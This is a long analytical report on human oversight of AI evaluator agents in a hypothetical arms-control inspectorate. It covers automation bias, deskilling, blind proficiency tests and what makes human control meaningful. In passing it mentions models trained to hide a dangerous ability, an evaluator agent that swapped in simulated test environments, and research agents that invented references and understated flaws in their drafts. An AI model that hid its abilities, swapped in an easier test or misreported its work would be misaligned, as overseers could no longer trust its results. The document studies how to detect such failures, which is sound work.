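An explanation may help a reviewer notice a wrong verdict. Pesapane's radiologists also read the mammograms with heat maps, which colour the areas that most influenced the AI's rating. With the maps, they followed the altered rating in 18% of cases when it came first, half the earlier rate, and the least experienced readers improved most. But every reader got the heat maps in the final round, after reading the cases twice. By then they had perhaps learned to doubt the AI, which could account for some of the improvement.

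Evidence from other studies is mixed. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI helped people more when it explained its answers, though this result is also exploratory. In one of Berger's datasets, expert dermatologists did no better with explanations than with plain AI advice. Across all the datasets, explanations did not consistently help people tell good advice from bad.

The kind of explanation probably matters. A heat map directs the reader to evidence she can inspect, as does a scanner that lists the relevant message numbers. A language model's written argument may make a wrong verdict more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this concern as plausible but reports finding no study that tested it directly. An inspectorate could require agents to cite the passages behind a verdict but withhold the argument and any confidence score until the inspector has decided.

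Training has had limited success. In the study by Skitka and colleagues, crews followed fewer wrong instructions after training on automation bias, but they missed just as many events that the aid had not flagged. It may be easier to teach people to question an alert than to keep searching when there isn't one.

An inspectorate can plant errors to measure what its reviewers miss, as it can with a scanner. With about 10 wrong drafts a year, it would learn very little from real mistakes, most of which nobody would discover. Suppose it secretly adds 50 drafts with known errors over a year and reviewers miss 18. Their miss rate would be 36%, with a plausible range of about 24% to 50%. That is precise enough to show whether reviewers catch many errors, and the results could also reveal teams or types of error with unusually high miss rates.

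None of the medical experiments tested whether regularly planting errors keeps reviewers alert over months of ordinary work. If the planted errors are too common, reviewers will become more suspicious and the measured miss rate will be too low. An inspectorate would also have to keep a secure list of the planted drafts and remove them before signing, because an invented accusation that reached a government would do the harm the practice is meant to prevent.

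Planted drafts measure how much the reviewers catch. To estimate how many wrong findings it signs, the inspectorate also needs the agents' error rate. It could track that rate by rerunning known cases after every update, as it would for a scanner. The radiologist Paola Clauser gave hospitals similar advice in an editorial on the mammogram study. Hall reports her warning that even experienced radiologists may overlook changes after a software update if they are used to the AI system performing well.

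### What transfers from doctors to inspectors

Inspectors would have much more time than most of the people in these experiments. In the mammogram study, readers took a median of 25 to 34 seconds per case, depending on the number of prompts, and the doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes. An inspector with a draft finding could spend days on it, read the original transcript and run the test again. The extra time should help where haste causes the errors, but it may help less where people are anchored to a number they have seen. Much of the error remained among the Greek teachers even though they had a checklist that gave them the right answer.

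Inspectors would get worse feedback than radiologists, who eventually learn from a biopsy or a later scan whether a patient had cancer. An inspector may never learn whether a state broke the agreement, because the accused government will deny it either way. So she would have few chances to discover that she trusts the agents too much.

Staffing might make the problem worse too. In the Greek experiment, an algorithm's harsh mark had the clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology. An inspectorate that tests AI models would probably recruit people like that. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these differences because the ranges for some of the groups overlap.

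None of the experiments included political pressure, which could push an inspector either way. If she overrules a machine's accusation, she has to explain herself to colleagues and perhaps to a board, but she can justify accepting it by citing the machine. This would make her more likely to accept the accusation, especially if other governments already expected a violation. But if the draft accuses a powerful state or one that pays much of the budget, she may find reasons to doubt a correct result, and scrutinising only unwelcome results will look like careful review.

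The inspectorate could hide the state's name from the first reviewers where the transcript doesn't reveal it. It could also compare how often reviewers overturn draft findings against different states. If they overturned 30% of the drafts against its largest funders and 10% of the drafts against everyone else, the agents might have been less accurate on the funders' models, or the reviewers might have been yielding to pressure. Senior inspectors could investigate by sending a mix of overturned drafts from both groups to new reviewers, with the states' names removed.

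## Keeping inspectors able to test without the agents

Hiding an agent's verdict from an inspector helps only if she can reach a sound verdict herself. An inspectorate would also need people who can test without the agents when an update breaks the agents, or when an accused state argues that they caused the error. Research on doctors, pilots and programmers shows how these skills fade or fail to develop, though it applies to inspectors only by analogy.

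### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes what happens to the operators of an industrial plant after its designers automate it. The designers automate whatever they can, and the operators must watch the machine and take over when it fails. A failure usually means something unusual has gone wrong, so taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation did. But the operators no longer do the ordinary work that kept them skilled.

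Bainbridge gives two reasons why operators' knowledge fades. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute. She also worried about the next generation, because the first supervisors of automated plants had earlier run plants by hand. The automated plants were "riding on their skills", which their successors would never have had a chance to learn. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

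If evaluator agents got 99 evaluations in 100 right, inspectors would have to work out what went wrong in the hundredth after years of hardly running any tests themselves.

### Loss of skill in experienced doctors and pilots

*AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a skill through disuse. The most discussed measurement comes from a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, which Zhou summarises in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). Four centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and their doctors then used it on some days but not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each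 done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't separate the effect of AI from other changes over those months. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate, but other differences between the patients may have lowered it. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and hurried doctors would have found fewer adenomas. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but chance could explain that drop. Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully because they were used to prompts.

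A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference chance could easily explain. Three did better afterwards and three did worse. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped and any effect may have worn off. The AI also didn't raise the experienced group's detection rate while they used it, so the Norwegian doctors may have relied on it less.

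Inspectors who worked with agents every day and had to test by hand at short notice would be more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones. But a loss of skill that disappears after some weeks of practice would matter much less than a permanent one, because an inspectorate can often postpone a finding until its inspectors have practised.

Airline pilots give a clearer idea of which abilities are vulnerable. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over. When they navigated without the flight computer, seven of the 16 misjudged when to abandon a landing, and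 only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

The researchers also switched off the automatic warnings and secretly made one altimeter faulty. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but the five who did not check the other altimeters all strayed from their assigned altitude. All the pilots reported thorough early training in navigation and none reported recent practice, which suggests a loss of skill. But the experiment can't show that automation caused the loss, because it had neither a comparison group nor a record of the same pilots' earlier performance.

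Other research supports the role of practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total experience did. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites a pooled analysis of 53 studies on how skills fade without practice. After a year without practice, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of people fresh from training. Skills that depend on thinking and accuracy, which are almost all that testing a model requires, faded faster than physical ones.

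### Newcomers who never acquire the skill

An inspector hired after the agents arrived may never have learned to test without them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes the skills workers already have from the formation of new ones. Researchers can study skill formation more rigorously than the loss of existing skills, because they can teach people something new and randomly choose who gets AI help.

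Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*, and the AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's higher scores to running into errors and fixing them independently.

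Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Programmers who asked it for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged between 65% and 86%, depending on their approach. Those who relied on it to write or fix the code averaged between 24% and 39%. But the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may simply have learned more. The experiment also tested learning over about an hour, so it can't show what happens over a career.

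Larger experiments have found that using AI can either weaken or improve people's later work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), which covers 1,222 people, those who had used an AI assistant did worse and gave up more easily once they had to work alone. In one of the experiments, participants solved fraction problems and could simply ask the assistant for the answer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised later scores on a supervised test without AI. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had the assistant explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they had to work without it.

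Little research has measured whether security testers, whose work is closest to an inspector's, lose skills by relying on agents. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) warns that using agents to probe systems and analyse logs may erode the skills of future professionals, and supports this with studies from other fields such as medicine. The evidence that newcomers learn less when a machine does the work for them is better than the evidence that experts forget. An inspectorate might do well for its first ten years with staff who learned to test by hand elsewhere, and discover only when they retired that their replacements had not learned to do so.

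### What an inspector has to be able to do

An inspector who reviews or defends an automated finding needs four practical skills. The first is building a simple test. Someone who has set up a practice computer and hidden a string in it will know where copies of it tend to remain, and will ask whether the model could have found one in a backup file.

An inspector must also be able to read a transcript closely enough to tell a real break-in from a lucky discovery. This requires reading code and commands, one of the abilities that suffered in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

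To reproduce a decisive run by hand, the inspector sets up a fresh practice computer, starts the model herself with the registered instructions and tools, and sees whether it succeeds again. A single failed run would prove little. She can also type in the commands from the transcript one by one. If they open the locked part of the computer, the break-in worked as recorded, but this doesn't establish how often the model would find the same route.

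Finally, she must recognise a faulty test environment, such as the puzzle in the joint exercise whose instructions gave the wrong file name. Casner's pilots noticed an odd reading but failed to check it against another instrument. An inspector could likewise notice a strange result without knowing which part of the set-up to examine.

### Why an inspectorate would neglect practice

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to explain why a well-run organisation might let these skills decline. Human skill adds less when the automated checker works well, so an organisation that minimises the total cost of training and errors will train people less as its checker improves. In their simulation, an organisation with a mediocre checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With a much better checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. The simulation's settings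 are invented, but the drop occurs even though nobody in the model is careless and the organisation bears the full cost of every error.

If an inspectorate starts training people only after the checker fails, there is a gap before the training helps. Suppose its unaided ability falls by 10% each month, and new training first helps four months after a failure. To have enough ability in each of those four months, the inspectorate must start the first month with about 1.37 times what it needs (1 ÷ 0.9³).

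### Required practice and blind tests

Some industries legally require a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return, and every operator takes an operating test each year. Airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Such minimums work only if someone records how much people practise. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later a government auditor found that the regulator was poorly placed to know how often they did.

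Hours of practice don't guarantee ability, so an inspectorate could also copy the blind tests of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW sends samples from inspections and investigations to national laboratories it has designated. To keep its status, a laboratory must normally take a test every calendar year, and its last three grades must include at least two As and a B, according to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). In March 2026, 29 laboratories in 24 countries were designated, but four were temporarily suspended, and suspended laboratories receive no real samples.

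In each test, the laboratories have 15 days to identify what is in six samples, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. One outside laboratory helps prepare the samples and another helps evaluate the answers. In the round that ended in March 2026, the organisers had added seven chemicals. Of the 25 laboratories graded for their analysis, 12 got an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D (OPCW, 2026). A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but got a D because it did not supply enough data to support any of them. Laboratories that make mistakes must explain the cause in writing before taking the next test.

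That grading rule would suit an inspectorate, whose findings need evidence as well as the right answer. In an AI version of the test, which is only a proposal here, an outside team could take several openly available models and train some to hide a dangerous ability. It could also plant a fault in some test environments. Inspectors would receive the models and ordinary software, but no evaluator agents, and have two weeks to report what each model can do. Some models and environments should be clean, because otherwise an inspector who suspected everything would score perfectly.

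An inspectorate could use both announced tests and draft findings with secretly planted errors. A laboratory knows when its test is coming and can prepare, so the grade reflects its best work. Planted errors would measure how carefully inspectors work on an ordinary day.

OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes how the organisation also pairs laboratories so that staff can train in each other's workplaces. Inspectors could similarly spend a few months at a national AI testing institute. Simulated cases would help too, though Bainbridge cautions that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated. She advises teaching general problem-solving strategies, and suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift.

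### What hand-run tests would cost

An inspectorate could do the equivalent by reserving a fixed share of evaluations for people. Suppose it has 40 inspectors and carries out 200 evaluations a year. For the reserved share, inspectors repeat a small version of the agents' test, with 20 practice computers and ten tries at each. Building the computers takes 100 hours, at 5 hours each. Reading the 200 transcripts takes another 100, at half an hour each, and running the model, fixing faults and writing the report takes 100 more. One evaluation done by hand therefore takes 300 hours. If an inspector works 1,500 hours a year and costs $150,000, the totals are as follows.

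| Share run by hand | Evaluations | Inspector hours | Full-time inspectors | Cost per year | Practice per inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 1,200 | 0.8 | $120,000 | 30 hours |
| 5% | 10 | 3,000 | 2 | $300,000 | 75 hours |
| 15% | 30 | 9,000 | 6 | $900,000 | 225 hours |

The minimum for reactor operators is at least 224 hours a year, so only the last row matches it. That much practice would take 15% of all the inspectors' time, which a small inspectorate might find hard to justify while real cases were waiting. It could instead divide the 5% share among ten inspectors, giving them 300 hours each. The other 30 would then review findings with almost no practice, and a few resignations among the ten could remove much of the inspectorate's ability to test by hand.

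The hand-run tests would also check the agents, but only roughly. A model that beats 20% of practice computers would average four out of 20, but could easily beat anywhere from one to seven by chance. A small test would miss moderate errors in the agents' scores. It would be more useful for exposing broken tasks and unclear instructions, which people notice when they do the work themselves. An inspectorate should choose the evaluations at random, because inspectors would probably pick the easy ones.

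### Whether the skill will still matter

The case against this spending is that agents may become so much better at testing than people that an inspectorate learns nothing from human tests. If an agent can get a model to break into 40 computers out of 100 and a person can get it to break into 10, the person's result only shows that the person is a weaker tester. Bainbridge herself called it "an impossible task" for an operator to judge whether a computer's decisions are right when the plant installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator.

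Past technology gives some support to this view. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence for deskilling as one contested observational study, an aviation example, and some small or correlational findings, and says that a large body of earlier research on other technologies points the other way. Gan and Gan also accept that an organisation may need little or no human reserve if it has a second, independent way to check its decisions or can safely delay them. An inspectorate might run agents from several developers, and it has more time to decide than a pilot does. But different agents can share errors, and a state that had broken the agreement would benefit from any delay.

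Checking a result often takes less skill than producing it. An inspector who would never have found a clever break-in can still replay the commands on a fresh computer, watch the hidden string appear and explain each step to the state's experts. Bainbridge similarly concluded that if people must check a plant computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with the computer can't trace where its reasoning went wrong.

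This reply works better for a successful break-in, where a person can repeat the commands, than for a report that a model scored below the limit. In the second case, the agents may have missed an approach that would have worked, and an inspector with weaker testing skills is unlikely to find it. Inspectors could still check that the agents ran the registered test on working computers, but their confidence that the model lacks the ability would depend mostly on the agents.

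Inspectors probably don't need to match the agents at finding weaknesses, and an inspectorate could let that skill decline. They would still need to build simple tests, read transcripts, replay decisive runs and spot broken test environments, so the reserved evaluations and blind tests should concentrate on those abilities. The inspectorate could also decline to issue a finding against a state until its staff had reproduced the decisive evidence without the agents. It would then have to record some real violations only as anomalies, because the evidence would be too complex for any inspector to follow.

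## When a signature amounts to human control

In a hypothetical case, two inspectors sign the same finding against a state, which says that a declared model broke into 31 of 100 practice computers. The test plan requires at least 29 break-ins for a finding. The first inspector spent half an hour on a summary written by the evaluator agent. The second read the transcripts of all 31 break-ins, replayed the commands on fresh computers and had the authority to refuse to sign. The signatures look identical, and with either one the inspectorate could truthfully say that a human approved the finding.

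The second signature is worth more partly because it is evidence that the finding is correct. If an inspector would never refuse to sign, her signature gives a government no extra reason to believe the finding. Suppose agents draft 200 findings a year and 10 are wrong, as in the earlier example. If the first inspector signs every draft, 5% of the signed findings are wrong, the same share as in the drafts. If the second inspector refuses 8 of the 10 wrong drafts and, by mistake, 19 of the 190 correct ones, she signs 173, of which 2 are wrong, or about 1.2%.

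The difference remains even when the finding is correct. If a delegate asks how the inspectorate knows that the model didn't just read a leftover file, the second inspector can describe what happened when she replayed the commands, while the first can only repeat the summary. Campaigners, philosophers and governments have debated a similar difference in the control of autonomous weapons since 2013, but their arguments apply to inspectors only by analogy.

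### Tracking and tracing

In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over each attack. It argued in later papers that someone who presses a fire button in response to a computer prompt, without clearly understanding the situation, does not really have control. The first inspector is in much the same position.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The second, tracing, requires that the system's conduct can be traced back to at least one person who understood what it could do and knew that others could hold them responsible for what it did. Neither condition requires a signature or a person steering the system from moment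 to moment.

A finding should depend on the treaty's definitions, the registered plan and any innocent explanation. An inspectorate could test whether a finding tracks these reasons by changing one of them and seeing whether the finding changes. If an inspector discovers that the hidden string was also in a backup file on three of the 31 computers, the count falls to 28 and the inspectorate should withdraw the draft. If managers would send it to the board anyway, the finding does not track the inspector's reasons, whether or not she signs. The earlier evaluator agent that replaced practice computers with simulated help desks would also fail the tracking condition, because the parties' reasons for testing were in the clause they had agreed to.

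Tracing fails in the first inspector's case because she signed without knowing how the agents had reached their result or how they might have gone wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the person who understands to be someone else, such as a designer. In an inspectorate, that might be the statistician who calculated the line at 29 or the engineer who measured the scanner's miss rate, but each knows only part of the case.

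One solution is for each person to sign for their own part. In the framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) expect organisations to divide oversight among several people and levels, as long as someone explicitly assigns the duties. The official who signs the whole finding would have to understand how the parts fit together and which of them could be wrong, but would not have to repeat everyone's work.

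### What governments have agreed about weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a new binding agreement. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) proposes a ban on weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and on weapons designed to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on targets, area and duration, along with supervision by people who can step in.

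The ICRC argues that the laws of war require judgement about particular circumstances, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. It says the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must make that judgement and remain accountable for it, so it "cannot be delegated to machine processes". The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* adds moral concerns about human agency, dignity and responsibility, and the ICRC considers these most acute when a weapon targets people. In 2024 the ICRC argued that human control should guide a treaty even if the text doesn't mention it. Its November 2026 statement to states, *Autonomous weapons*, uses the phrase "meaningful human control" in its title.

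The United States prefers the term "judgment" to "control". Since 2012 its defence department has required that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise judgement before launch by choosing where and when to activate a weapon, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still intervene afterwards.

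The wording would matter to an inspectorate too. Under the American version, an official might exercise judgement by approving the test plan and then let the agents issue whatever results followed. By the ICRC's reasoning, a person would have to judge each case before the inspectorate accused anyone.

On 4 September 2026 the expert group in Geneva agreed by consensus on a text about lethal autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the agreement, among nearly 130 countries, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The group's chair presented the text to delegates the following week. According to the automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the text defines lethal autonomous weapons, requires control and human judgement, and includes measures on responsibility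 and accountability.

States still disagreed, according to the same transcript. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. India warned against stigmatising the technology and preferred further deliberation. Austria, South Africa and Switzerland wanted negotiations to begin. Austria also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. Earlier in the year, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants had objected that the draft no longer included agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability.

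The treaty's review conference in November settled little of this. Halfway through, 98 states supported a binding instrument, by the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own count (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 20 November the conference extended the expert group's drafting work to 2028 but did not agree to negotiate a new protocol, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The conference left the experts to recommend whether the text should be legally binding.

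After more than ten years, governments have agreed that people must exercise judgement and control over these weapons, but not on detailed guidance about what those people must do. An AI agreement that merely required "human approval" of findings could have the same weakness, because the first inspector would meet that requirement.

### How far the weapons analogy fits

An evaluator agent is more like the software that armed forces use to help people make decisions, for example by suggesting targets for an officer to approve, than like an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's paper excludes such software from its analysis. The expert group's talks concern machines that, according to its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The official debate therefore gives little direct help with an approval that comes after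 a machine's recommendation and before any action.

An inspector usually has far more time than a soldier. The operator of a missile-defence system may have seconds to cancel a shot, while an inspector can spend weeks on a draft finding. According to the ICRC, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must assess in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. An inspector instead assesses one result after the agents have finished and before anyone acts on it, so she doesn't need to predict everything an agent might do if she can check what it did.

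This advantage disappears when the agents report that a model scored below the limit, because the inspector has no break-in to replay. Like the commander, she then depends on how well people tested the machine beforehand.

A weapon's mistake can kill immediately, whereas a wrong finding does most of its harm through later decisions, when a board considers it and governments impose sanctions or go to war. Each step is a chance to catch the error, but officials may assume that someone has already checked the evidence. The eventual harm could be much greater than that of a single strike.

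The inspector may also not have weeks to check a finding in a crisis. Governments already preparing military action might demand one within days, leaving the inspector little more time to check it than the first inspector spent. The inspectorate could instead report an anomaly and list the checks it had not finished. Governments might act on the anomaly anyway, but they couldn't claim that the inspectorate had established the facts.

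The ICRC's concern about dignity has less force here, because the agent isn't choosing a person to kill. But a government that faces sanctions can reasonably demand an explanation from someone who understands the evidence and could have decided differently. That demand justifies employing the second inspector, but not adding the first inspector's signature to a machine's verdict. It is a reason to keep human judgement even if agents make fewer mistakes than inspectors do, though someone who thinks only accuracy matters could argue that human judgement would then only add errors. The earlier meta-analysis, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, lends this argument some support.

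### When oversight rules protect the machine

In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore help to legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the human in charge when they should be defending the tool. Gaube and colleagues similarly warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

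An inspectorate with 40 conscientious people who sign whatever the agents produce would fit Green's description. Their signatures could make governments more likely to believe the findings without making the findings more accurate, and the inspectorate would have less reason to fix the agents.

Green proposes that, before using an algorithm for a particular decision, institutions should justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review. An inspectorate could treat the agents' results as leads for human investigation, and issue no findings that depended on sign-off, until its inspectors had caught enough planted errors. The parties would have to decide how many were enough and what risk of a false finding was acceptable.

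Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal duty of this kind. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

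Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border work. Of these duties, this comes closest to sign-off on a finding, because in both cases people must confirm a machine's result about a particular party before it has consequences. The rule was not written for treaty inspections, so it is only an analogy.

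Green's objection applies to parts of Article 14. A regulator can easily check whether a system has a stop button, but would find it much harder to check whether the person beside it would recognise an error. A duty to stay aware of automation bias may also achieve little, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse after receiving faulty advice. But if an organisation gives its reviewers no authority or training, a legal duty provides grounds for a complaint. Without that duty, the organisation could also remove the reviewers altogether.

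### An experiment with approval gates

An experiment published in June 2026 offers some evidence that human approval helps when the approver can stop a result. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had AI agents carry out 280 social science projects, each using one of four health or population datasets. The agents chose a question, analysed the data and drafted a paper. Three experts, who did not know which set-up had produced each project, looked for critical failures such as invented references, questions the data couldn't answer and conclusions that contradicted the results.

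In the main comparison of 200 projects, half ran without human involvement. In the other half, a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication, at three separate gates. These projects also used fixed, repeatable code to prepare the data and calculate the statistics, while the others used code written by the AI. Critical failures occurred in 72% of the projects without human involvement and 16% of those with the gates and fixed code.

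The gates don't account for all of that drop. In the remaining 80 projects, the researchers switched the gates and the fixed code on and off separately, with 20 projects in each combination.

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| Code written by the AI | 45% failed | 70% failed |

The gates reduced failures by 15 percentage points with fixed code and 25 without it. Fixed code reduced them by 25 points with gates and 35 without. With fixed code, there were 4 failures in 20 projects with gates and 7 in 20 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gated projects also used additional AI agents for the approval step, so the human decision may not account for the whole improvement.

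Zhu and colleagues counted a project as a success if a person refused to publish it because of a flaw. This makes sense if the aim is to keep false claims out of print, but a gate that blocked every project would have had no failures. They don't report the number of refusals, though it was probably substantial. In the main comparison, 35 of the 100 gated projects lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect but only 16 counted as failures, so people had presumably stopped at least 19.

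Refusing a correct finding could let a state continue to violate an agreement, whereas refusing a sound paper delays a publication. An inspectorate would therefore need to know how many good drafts its gates rejected. It would also want to know how long each decision took, which the experiment did not measure.

In one project, the agents proposed to measure whether a Chinese health insurance scheme for rural residents had reduced inflammation, by comparing them with people in cities. The method assumed that the two groups had been following similar trends before the scheme began, but a check in the fixed code showed that they hadn't. The AI's early drafts understated the problem and treated a narrower sample as a possible repair. Later rounds of review made the flaw explicit, and at the last gate the human, who had evidence that didn't depend on the AI's own account of its work, declined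 to publish.

The first two gates came before anyone had seen the results, much like approval of a registered test plan. An inspectorate could have one person approve the plan and another decide on the finding afterwards. With only a single signature at the end, the signer would have to judge the method already knowing which state would be accused.

### Conditions for signing

Gaube and colleagues describe error detection as one aim of oversight. Its success depends on whether an error can be detected, whether the overseer can recognise it, and whether the available interventions are effective. This suggests five conditions for signing off a finding against a state: time, access to evidence, competence, the power to refuse and a written reason. An inspectorate would need to test these proposed conditions.

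The time an inspector needs depends on how close the result is to the line. In the case with 31 break-ins, the finding would fail if three of them were false. The second inspector would therefore need to read all 31 transcripts, at half an hour each, and replay each break-in on a clean computer that takes five hours to build, which comes to about 170 hours, or just over four weeks. If the model had broken into 60 computers, 32 of the break-ins would have to be false before the finding failed. She could then read all 60 transcripts and replay ten break-ins chosen at random, which would take about 80 hours. If 32 were false, the chance that all ten were sound would be less than 1 in 5,000. The inspectorate could set minimum times in this way, so that inspectors don't check less because a board meeting is near.

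She also needs access to the transcripts, the practice computers, the version of each agent, and a log of every restart and excluded run. If the confidential "evaluations bot" released only a verdict, an official could sign only the narrower statement that the agreed program ran on the agreed hardware and returned a passing result for the model. The parties could decide in advance how much weight to give such a statement, but presenting it as a finding that a person had verified would be misleading.

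A competent inspector must be able to test a model without the agents, so the inspectorate could restrict sign-off to people who have recently passed a blind test. She should also know which mistakes the current agents tend to make and how often the scanner missed staged breaches, because this helps her decide where to look.

A manager can undermine an inspector's power to refuse by asking another inspector to sign. Suppose each inspector misses 36% of wrong drafts and the manager asks up to three of them. If they judge independently, 74% of wrong drafts will get a signature (1 − 0.64³). The inspectorate should therefore record every refusal and show it to the next inspector. If the head of the inspectorate wants to issue the finding anyway, they should sign it personally and tell the board that an inspector refused.

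A refusal shouldn't be final either, because an inspector who favoured the accused state could then block every finding against it. A refusal could instead stop the draft until a small panel had examined the inspector's reasons or the inspectorate had gathered new evidence. Inspectors would also need protection from losing their posts or next assignments because of an unpopular refusal.

Whether she signs or refuses, the inspector should write down her reason before she reads the agent's argument. "I have reviewed the evidence and agree" could appear on any finding. It would be more useful to write, for example, that she replayed 31 break-ins on clean computers, that 30 worked, and that 30 is still above the threshold. A colleague can repeat those steps to check whether she is right. Because an agent could also write a convincing reason for her, the colleague should question her about it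 in person, with the agent switched off.

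## How inspectors defended their findings, from Iraq to Iran

An inspector may have to explain why she signed a finding to governments that want a different answer. The heads of two inspection bodies had to do this at the United Nations Security Council in early 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq. In 2025 the head of the IAEA had to defend his agency's work on Iran after Israel had attacked the country. No AI system produced the findings in either case, so these cases apply to evaluator agents only by analogy.

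### The return to Iraq

UN inspectors destroyed large quantities of Iraqi weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, but left in December 1998. They returned on 27 November 2002 under Resolution 1441, in which the Security Council gave Iraq a last chance to show that it had disarmed. Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, the UN commission that dealt with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while Mohamed ElBaradei led the IAEA, which dealt with nuclear weapons.

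Blix and ElBaradei reported to the UN Security Council on 27 January, 14 February and 7 March 2003. In his January report, *An Update on Inspection* (2003), Blix said that Iraq had given inspectors access to sites but had not answered old questions about its weapons. He did not presume either way whether banned weapons remained. ElBaradei said in his January report, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003), that inspectors had found no prohibited nuclear activity at the buildings Iraq had built or altered since 1998.

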